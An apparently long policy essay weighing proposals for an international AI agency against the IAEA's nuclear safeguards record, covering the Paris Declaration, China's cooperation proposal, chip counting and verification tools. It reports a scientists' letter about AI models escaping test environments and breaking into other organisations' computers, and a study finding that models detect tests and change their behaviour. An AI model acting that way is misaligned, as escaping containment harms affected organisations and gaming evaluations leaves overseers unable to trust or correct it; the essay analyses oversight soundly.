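Guterres, who had mentioned the IAEA in 2023, welcomed the call and repeated its request to member states, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). In The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore had joined because the risks cross borders.

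Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He wanted the European Union and the United States to enforce their existing laws, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. A Norwegian interviewer asked Støre's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal would change. Micaelsen said governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic means they had, because a few companies in a few countries were doing the most advanced work.

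### The scientists' letter

On 13 October 2026 a group of scientists published a letter about AI models that had escaped from their test environments and broken into other organisations' computers. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* gives 463 signatories from 34 countries, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI. They made three recommendations:

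- Organisations that build or test models capable of cyberattacks should contain them securely, and should begin by cutting them off from all outside networks, which engineers call air gapping.
- Governments and experts should set up an international body to standardise safer ways of giving such models access to the internet. The body would also be "mandated to record and track containment failures".
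- Organisations must report these failures to the body, which would eventually make them public.

BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) uses the word "regulator", but the recommendations don't cover licences, inspectors, penalties or nuclear history. None of the three versions of the IAEA fits them well. A public register of failures has more to do with preventing accidents than with catching governments that cheat.

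The order also differs from that of nuclear safeguards, which began with mild rules that became stricter. The scientists want the strictest rule immediately, and the new body would then work out when developers could relax it. The closest nuclear parallel is the Agreed Declaration of 1945, under which three governments withheld industrial know-how until safeguards existed. That restriction lost its purpose as other countries learned to build reactors themselves. Air gapping might last longer if developers believed that their competitors were keeping to it, but a register of failures would provide evidence of that only after something had gone wrong.

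The register would also have the old problem of correctness and completeness. Even if every report in it were accurate, it could still miss failures that companies hid or never noticed.

In September six American companies had signed an accord with the White House that had no formal means of enforcement. The scientists argued that such voluntary promises were not enough. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the scientists' statement and regards the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems.

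### How common each version is

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz groups them by the problem they address: the early years of a technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. She does not group them by which of the three versions of the IAEA's history they rely on, so the review does not show how many authors rely on each. It also does not measure how popular the nuclear analogy is, because Hatz searched only for works that use it. She thinks nuclear models dominate proposals about catastrophic risk and international security, while the EU's AI Act and other initiatives borrow more from product safety law.

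Some of the researchers Hatz describes support a strong international body from the start. Emery-Xu and colleagues revive the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control, although they accept that it has no modern precedent and would require governments to give up much of their sovereignty. Hatz finds that researchers more often treat the failure of the Baruch Plan as a warning. Boudreaux and colleagues, for instance, conclude that rivals will not think a plan is fair if it locks in one country's lead.

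O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which he modelled on Eisenhower's programme, is a clear example of a proposal that draws on the IAEA's role as promoter. Participating countries would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely, and restrict the supply of chips and other essential inputs to countries that stayed out. The supply restriction makes the proposal stricter than the original, since Eisenhower's government sold reactors without requiring buyers to put all their nuclear work under safeguards.

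Boudreaux and colleagues also offer an explanation that fits none of the three versions, applying the bargaining account of safeguards to AI. They argue that the NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. On this view, a weak agency doesn't grow into a strong one by itself, and an AI treaty will have to wait until the leading powers agree on what they would gain from restraint.

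Critics say that AI is too different from nuclear technology for these precedents to be useful. Hatz replies that a precedent can help even when it doesn't transfer, because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is a fair defence of the research, but a weaker one of a politician who mentions the IAEA in an interview. Hatz left out works that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth.

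### Paris, Shanghai and the IAEA of 1957

On 9 November 2026 nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments as Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Five of these governments had also joined the September call at its launch. The United States and China were again absent, but this time the American companies Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, while Google, Meta and xAI did not.

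The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models and to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to keep the ability to shut down their models, even during training. They will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The declaration creates no new agency and leaves oversight to national authorities. The signatories agreed only to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be" for sharing reports of serious incidents.

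Belfield could reasonably cite the declaration as support. The signatories want the existing network of national institutes to make evaluations more comparable, which is close to the early stages of his plan. But they did not say that an agency should follow, so later calling Paris the first stage of one would repeat the mistake of reading a plan for INFCIRC/153 into the Statute.

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a different body, a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its provisional seat. The Chinese government presented it mainly as a way to spread the benefits of AI, especially to developing countries, and to bring national rules and technical standards closer together.

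Of the two, the Chinese project looks more like the IAEA of 1957. It is meant to be an organisation with members and a headquarters, and it offers poorer countries access to a technology that a few rich ones control. The Paris Declaration, which has no staff or statute, is more like the efforts of Western nuclear suppliers, from 1957 onwards, to agree on common terms. One difference is that companies signed the Declaration as equals of governments, whereas no company signed the suppliers' terms that way.

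China's 2025 proposal resembles only the half of the IAEA that promotes nuclear technology. In 1957 the IAEA's Statute already gave inspectors wide rights of access under safeguards, and both superpowers were members. The Chinese proposal included no comparable right. If members later wanted inspections, governments that had joined for the technology would have to negotiate that right.

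## What the AI proposals leave out of the nuclear record

Critics objected to an "IAEA for AI" within weeks of OpenAI's suggestion in May 2023, mostly because AI is a different kind of technology. Afina and Lewis (2023) wrote that the nuclear model "would not work at all well for AI". Another weakness is that the proposals leave out or pass quickly over eight parts of the IAEA's record. The drafters of a charter could deal with some of these themselves, such as the dual mandate and the definition of what inspectors count. Most of the others depend on what governments will accept, above all those of the United States and China.

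### Three common criticisms

Belfield, whose plan is the most detailed, answers three criticisms of the comparison: that governments do not agree on the danger, that AI is intangible software, and that the IAEA itself has failed.

Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argued that countries will not act together until they agree that a threat is credible and on what it consists of. He thought nobody had yet established a credible way AI could destroy the world. Belfield replies that the main governments already agree that advanced AI could endanger national security, and that tests of new models will show how serious each risk is. Concern at the UN has grown since then. In September 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN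 Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

The nuclear record supports Belfield on founding an agency and Stewart on strengthening one. The IAEA's founders agreed on less than people now tend to assume. Röhrlich thinks it is too simple to say that Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and several people involved believed they could not stop it. The Additional Protocol, which strengthened safeguards, came only after Iraq had shown governments a specific danger.

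On software, Belfield answers that training a model is a physical process, even though the finished model is intangible. If trends continue, he expects the largest training runs of 2030 to need 5 gigawatts of power and tens of millions of advanced chips. This is a good answer about training, but it does not cover what happens to the model afterwards.

Belfield writes that most assessments find the IAEA remarkably successful, but he cites only one. The agency was good at accounting for declared material, but it missed Iraq's secret programme for ten years. Whether it is a good model for an AI agency depends on whether that agency would check what is declared or look for what is hidden.

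### Fifty-one years

Hatz lists the speed of AI among the standard objections to the IAEA model. Governments took 51 years to get from the Baruch Plan to the Additional Protocol. The IAEA needed more than three years to approve rules for small reactors, and it carried out its first inspection five years after its founding. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-2, which it had released four years earlier, and another increase of that size is possible by 2030. Guterres has urged nations to establish AI safeguards within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 24 November 2026).

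RSIS (2023), a Singapore school of international studies, replies that AI regulation need not repeat decades of back and forth if governments go about it properly. This is true of drafting, since governments wrote INFCIRC/153 in under a year. Inspectors also moved quickly in Iraq, arriving within two months of the Security Council's order. But most of the delay did not come from drafting. Procedures for finding secret plants were written in 1947, and a fifty-year wait followed.

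Baker (2023) has a more practical answer in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. He wants an initial, incomplete verification system for AI, with enough legal authority for governments to close its gaps quickly if they decide to. This is planned sequencing in the strict sense, because the people building the first stage would provide for the next. Baker notes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones.

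That order of events does not prove that the weak systems produced the strong ones, and Baker himself says that Iraq's near success drove governments to strengthen safeguards. His advice is still sensible. The clause that later allowed environmental sampling was easy to include in 1971. Similar drafting could save an AI agency some years, but it can't make governments agree sooner.

### What an inspected country would get

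Countries accepted nuclear inspection in exchange for fuel, technology and some assurance that their neighbours were not building bombs. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Klein and Patrick of whether the NPT's version of this exchange could be applied to AI. Under the NPT, access to peaceful technology depends on compliance with safeguards.

Belfield proposes offering countries chips. This might work well on a country that wants advanced chips and cannot make them, but the agency would not own the chips or control their export. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that export controls belong to governments and to groups such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, not to the IAEA, and that an AI body would likewise depend on governments acting together outside its mandate. If a government with chips to sell decided to supply an ally without inspection, the agency would be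 in the same position as the IAEA in the late 1950s, when suppliers sold reactors directly to other countries.

Access to AI models is a weaker offer because so many are already free. Klyman and Piliero (2024) wrote in *AI and the A-bomb* that anyone could download many models just one generation behind the best. A country content with those would have little reason to admit inspectors in exchange for slightly newer ones.

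Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, suggests offering assurance instead. Britain and the United States already test the leading companies' models before release, and he asks why the other 191 countries should not have the same assurance. This is a real benefit, similar to what the IAEA gives countries with no nuclear industry, but it goes to countries that would not be hosting the inspections. Klyman and Piliero estimate that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. Neither would gain much from chips, models or test results that an agency supplied. The most valuable thing it could offer each is reliable information about the other, which is worth having only if both agree to be inspected.

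### Inspecting the leaders

The NPT did not oblige the five recognised nuclear powers to accept inspection. An AI agency could not copy this exemption, because its inspectors would most need to see the data centres of the leading countries and would have little to inspect without them.

Baker gives the best reply, pointing out that the superpowers did accept inspectors under other treaties. In several agreements limiting nuclear weapons, Washington and Moscow told each other how many weapons they had and where they were based, then checked these declarations by satellite and on-site inspection. The locations of those bases are at least as sensitive as the address of a data centre. Baker knows of no major failure in the strongest of these systems.

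These treaties are a better precedent than the IAEA for inspections in the United States and China, but under them the superpowers inspected each other directly, without relying on an international agency. Both had nuclear weapons and worried about the other's, so each gained the same access it gave. If Washington and Beijing wanted a similar deal on AI, they might not need a new agency, and founding one would not give them a reason to make a deal they did not want.

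Klyman and Piliero ask for less. They think governments cannot stop AI from spreading and should concentrate on limiting how countries use it. One of their models is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which obliged American and Soviet forces to warn each other of dangerous manoeuvres. They suggest adapting it so that each country would announce dangerous AI incidents or the start of a large training run. They also recall that the Americans shared with the Soviets a technology for locking nuclear weapons with codes, because each side was safer if the other's weapons were secure. Governments could accept measures like these without admitting inspectors, but each country would have to trust the other's announcements.

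No charter can solve this problem. A drafter can write equal duties for everyone, but the leading powers decide whether to sign.

### Companies, and Grossi's doubts

As Röhrlich notes, governments held most of the risky nuclear technology in the 1950s, while companies now lead in AI. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable AI models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. Stewart pointed out the same difference, according to Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*. An agreement between governments applies to a company only if the company's government passes a law and enforces it.

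The contrast is real but smaller than critics suggest, since companies' interests shaped nuclear safeguards from the 1960s onwards. West Germany, Japan and Brazil all sought limits on inspection to protect their firms. The usual solution was to make each government responsible for the companies on its territory. Klyman and Piliero point out that governments are also responsible for their companies' activities in space. An AI charter could copy this rule, which would solve the legal part of the problem.

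Accascina thinks the companies have their own reasons to cooperate. They already submit models for voluntary tests because they can cite the results as a credential. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, adds that they may publish more about their models to avoid stricter laws. Both motives are plausible, but they are weakest when a company has something to hide, which is when inspection matters most. South Africa, for example, let nuclear inspectors in only after dismantling its bombs.

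The companies also disagree with one another. Inc. Russia, citing the American outlet The Information, says that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were setting up a joint standards body in autumn 2026 but had not settled the main questions. The heads of Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia opposed such rules, saying these would mainly protect today's market leaders from competition.

In an interview reported on 7 July in RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi said he was not a great supporter of what some people call AI governance. He thought the world of algorithms was so complex that it was almost impossible to keep up with developments in Russia, China and the United States, and asked how anyone could put them all in one bag and pretend to govern them. He favoured a practical approach based on some common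 criteria, and wanted to work with the leading companies, as the IAEA works with Russia's Rosatom, to secure certain minimum guarantees. He said he was generally optimistic about AI.

According to the headline, Grossi opposes global control of AI, but his remarks allow for common criteria and minimum guarantees, which are roughly what the signatories of the Paris Declaration wanted. His example of Rosatom is less helpful, because it is a state corporation and the IAEA deals with it under agreements with the Russian government. His point about complexity is a fair objection to governing all of AI. However, the IAEA never tried to govern all of nuclear science, and instead kept count of fissile material, which every bomb needs.

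### Chips compared with fissile material

Nuclear safeguards depend on a material that inspectors can measure and a known amount of it, the "significant quantity", that could be enough for a bomb. AI is built from data, algorithms and computing power, and the Peace Research Center Prague considers computing power the most tangible of the three. Specialised chips are therefore the natural thing for inspectors to count.

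| | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Is it necessary? | Yes, for every nuclear weapon | Yes, for training the most advanced models |
| How can inspectors count it? | As items, or by measurement when it is liquid, gas or powder | As items with identity numbers |
| How much matters? | About 8 kg of plutonium, a figure the IAEA has kept for decades | An amount of computing that falls as methods improve |
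| Can a cheat copy the product? | No, each bomb needs its own material | Yes, once somebody has trained the model |

Chips are easier to safeguard than plutonium in one respect. A data centre either has a particular chip or does not, whereas measurement errors at a large reprocessing plant can amount to many kilograms of plutonium. Baker estimates that inspecting large data centres would cost about the same as, or less than, the nuclear inspections that countries already accept. His optimism depends on engineers first developing secure and affordable ways to check what chips are doing without exposing their owners' secrets. He also thinks countries will probably tolerate less for AI than they did for nuclear weapons, at least while they give AI's risks a low priority.

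Counting chips, however, would reveal little about what they are used for. Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear technology has hard lines between peaceful and military use, and that AI has none, since a system that helps design medicines might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They exaggerate how clear the nuclear lines are, describing plutonium reprocessing as having no peaceful purpose although civilian plants have reprocessed fuel since the 1960s. Röhrlich replies that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line lay, and that governments drew it through negotiation. Governments could negotiate lines for AI too, but they would have to base them on what a model can do, which is harder to measure than enrichment.

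A uranium sample has the same enrichment whether or not an inspector is testing it. According to Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, recent AI models can detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour, and giving the testers full access to the model and its training records does not solve the problem.

The usual way around this is to regulate training runs by size, as Belfield proposes with his threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But programmers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing. If, for example, the computing needed for a given capability halved every year, a developer whose model would take 10²⁶ operations today could wait a year and build it below the threshold, without hiding any chips or breaking any rules. In ten years, the same model would take about a thousandth as many operations.

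Baker says regulators should update the threshold so that it still covers dangerous training runs as methods improve, which in practice would mean lowering it. Belfield expects the threshold to rise so that it applies only to the few largest developers. They can both be right only if the danger always lies in the newest and largest systems. If a fixed ability is dangerous, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon, more developers will acquire it every year and the agency will have to inspect more of them. Nuclear weapons are dangerous in this second way, since a bomb of 1945 design would still destroy a city. Belfield accepts that large improvements in algorithms, or in ways of spreading training across many sites, would make his plans much less attractive.

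A charter could let the agency's board change the threshold without a new treaty, but the IAEA's experience suggests that the board might not use this power. The IAEA kept its significant quantities despite doubts about them, partly because lower figures would have cost more.

Copying is a harder problem to fix. Suppose an inspector accounts for a trained model as if it were plutonium. The company has one model at the start of the year and one at the end, and it has received and shipped none, so the books balance even if an employee has copied the model onto a drive and taken it home. Klyman and Piliero add that once a company has released a model openly, almost nothing can stop its spread, and users can remove its safety features easily and cheaply. Accounting for chips can help control who trains the most advanced models, but not who later obtains them.

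### Who would tip off the inspectors?

Inspectors exposed Iraq's programme with help from outside the ordinary safeguards system: a defector, foreign intelligence and a Security Council mandate that Iraq accepted after losing a war. An AI agency would need similar help to find an undeclared data centre or training run, but it could not count on a military defeat to secure access for its inspectors.

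Krawec's study offers the best partial substitute. She examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses in state evaluation, its roughly annual review of each country's whole nuclear programme, and asked whether each could work for AI. The IAEA compares what the country reports, what inspectors find, and all other information, including published sources and what other countries volunteer. A false statement in one source may then conflict with the others. Krawec rates the tools by technical difficulty, how much international cooperation they need, whether anyone would want to use them, and how soon they could be ready.

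| IAEA tool | Version for AI | Krawec's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Database of published information | Public database of model releases, research papers, patents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reports by countries | Extra disclosures by companies on audits, misuse and safety tests | Medium |
| Itemised lists of nuclear material | Confidential lists of the hardware in each data centre | Low |

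The database gets the highest rating because nobody has to consent to it, so independent researchers could build one for AI without waiting for a treaty. The IAEA's version collects news, company announcements, scientific articles and social media posts twice a day, and software tags them by country and by stage of the nuclear fuel cycle. Analysts then check the entries for the countries assigned to them. The hardware lists get the lowest rating because they require an agency with the power to demand them, which the proposals are still trying to create.

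A database like this would correct one mistake the IAEA made in the 1980s, when it neglected published information about Iraq. Large data centres are also hard to hide, and Krawec suggests studying whether thermal images could reveal how much energy a centre uses. At Tarmiya in Iraq, however, a huge electricity supply gave inspectors a clue but no proof. Inspectors would learn even less from an image of a busy data centre, since the same chips can train a new model or run an old one for customers.

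For anything more specific, the agency would probably depend on national intelligence services, as the IAEA does. The American and Chinese services could watch each other's companies but would have strong reasons not to report on their own. Each government would then dismiss the other's tips as politically motivated, and might be right. Employees might be a better source. The Iraqi defectors were insiders, and AI companies have many employees who can resign without having to flee the country. A charter could protect people who report violations, but governments would still have to honour that protection.

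The IAEA must also leave enforcement to others when it finds a violation, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) stresses. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) looks at whether the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has done better. The OPCW can launch a "challenge inspection" at about 12 hours' notice, so its inspectors have stronger formal rights than the IAEA's. In 2021 it suspended Syria's privileges for violating the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Russia supported Syria and the Security Council took no tougher measures. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian troops had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but the OPCW opened no official investigation.

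Wasil thinks the reports and briefings of a trusted agency were essential to governments during their years of argument about Iran. But his examples show that better access rights do not solve the problem of enforcement. An AI agency that reported to the Security Council would rely on the Council to act, and two of the five governments with vetoes there would be the main subjects of the agency's inspections.

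### Promoting AI while policing it

The IAEA both promotes and inspects nuclear energy, and Belfield wants his agency to do the same for AI. Law and Ho (2023), in *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance*, ask what can be learned from this dual role. Their sources include two studies of peaceful nuclear assistance and proliferation: Fuhrmann's *Spreading temptation* (2009) and Brown and Kaplow's *Talking peace, making weapons* (2014).

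The main argument for copying the dual mandate is that it encourages countries to join. Like India in the 1950s, countries without their own AI industry would have little reason to join an agency that offered only inspection. Krawec thinks the IAEA's technical cooperation, which gives members in good standing access to technology and training, deserves study as a model for AI.

The strongest argument against giving an AI agency a promotional role is that promotion can spread the danger faster than inspection contains it. India's 1974 nuclear test is an example, and most of the IAEA's technical assistance came without inspections. There is also little need to promote AI. In 1957 nuclear power could not yet compete with coal and oil, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within months of its release in 2022.

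Of the eight omissions, this one is the easiest to fix when designing the agency. The charter could make every benefit, including training and expert visits, conditional on inspection. It could also favour benefits that the agency can withdraw, such as online access to a model, which the provider can cut off, over downloaded models, which nobody can take back. The agency could teach countries to test AI systems before helping them build any. Some governments would object, as India did in the 1950s to conditions that outlasted the original gift. They might prefer the Chinese proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which offers benefits without a comparable right of inspection.

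### Optional powers

The IAEA's strongest tool for finding undeclared activities, the Additional Protocol, is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021. If an AI agency also made its strongest inspections optional, the countries with the most to hide could decline them, and inspectors who found no violations in the countries that accepted would still know little about the rest.

Belfield's chip agreement partly addresses this, because a country that refused the agency's safeguards would lose access to the best chips. In the nuclear case, countries could often refuse without a penalty. Countries that can make good chips themselves would lose the least. Baker's flexible authorities might also help, if members agreed at the start that the board could tighten inspections later. But governments that would reject a strong power in ten years may also object to a clause that allows it. Even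 a power that governments have accepted may fail when it is used, as the special inspection did in North Korea.

Wasil thinks it unrealistic to expect any country to comply forever, and cites the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. In his view, an AI agreement only has to last long enough for researchers to learn how to control advanced systems, which might take a joint international laboratory 10, 30 or 50 years. This sensibly lowers the standard for success. It also makes it more important how long members keep consenting, because an agreement that collapsed after five years might leave them racing to catch up on whatever they had postponed.

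Even people who favour an IAEA for AI are waiting for others to agree to it. In the autumn of 2026, according to Inc. Russia, Sam Altman described three possible futures to OpenAI's staff. One involved the IAEA-style agency that OpenAI had proposed in 2023, whose work would depend on cooperation with the countries building the most advanced models, including China. Altman complained that there were few workable ideas for slowing AI down, and said OpenAI could not currently let itself fall behind its rivals.
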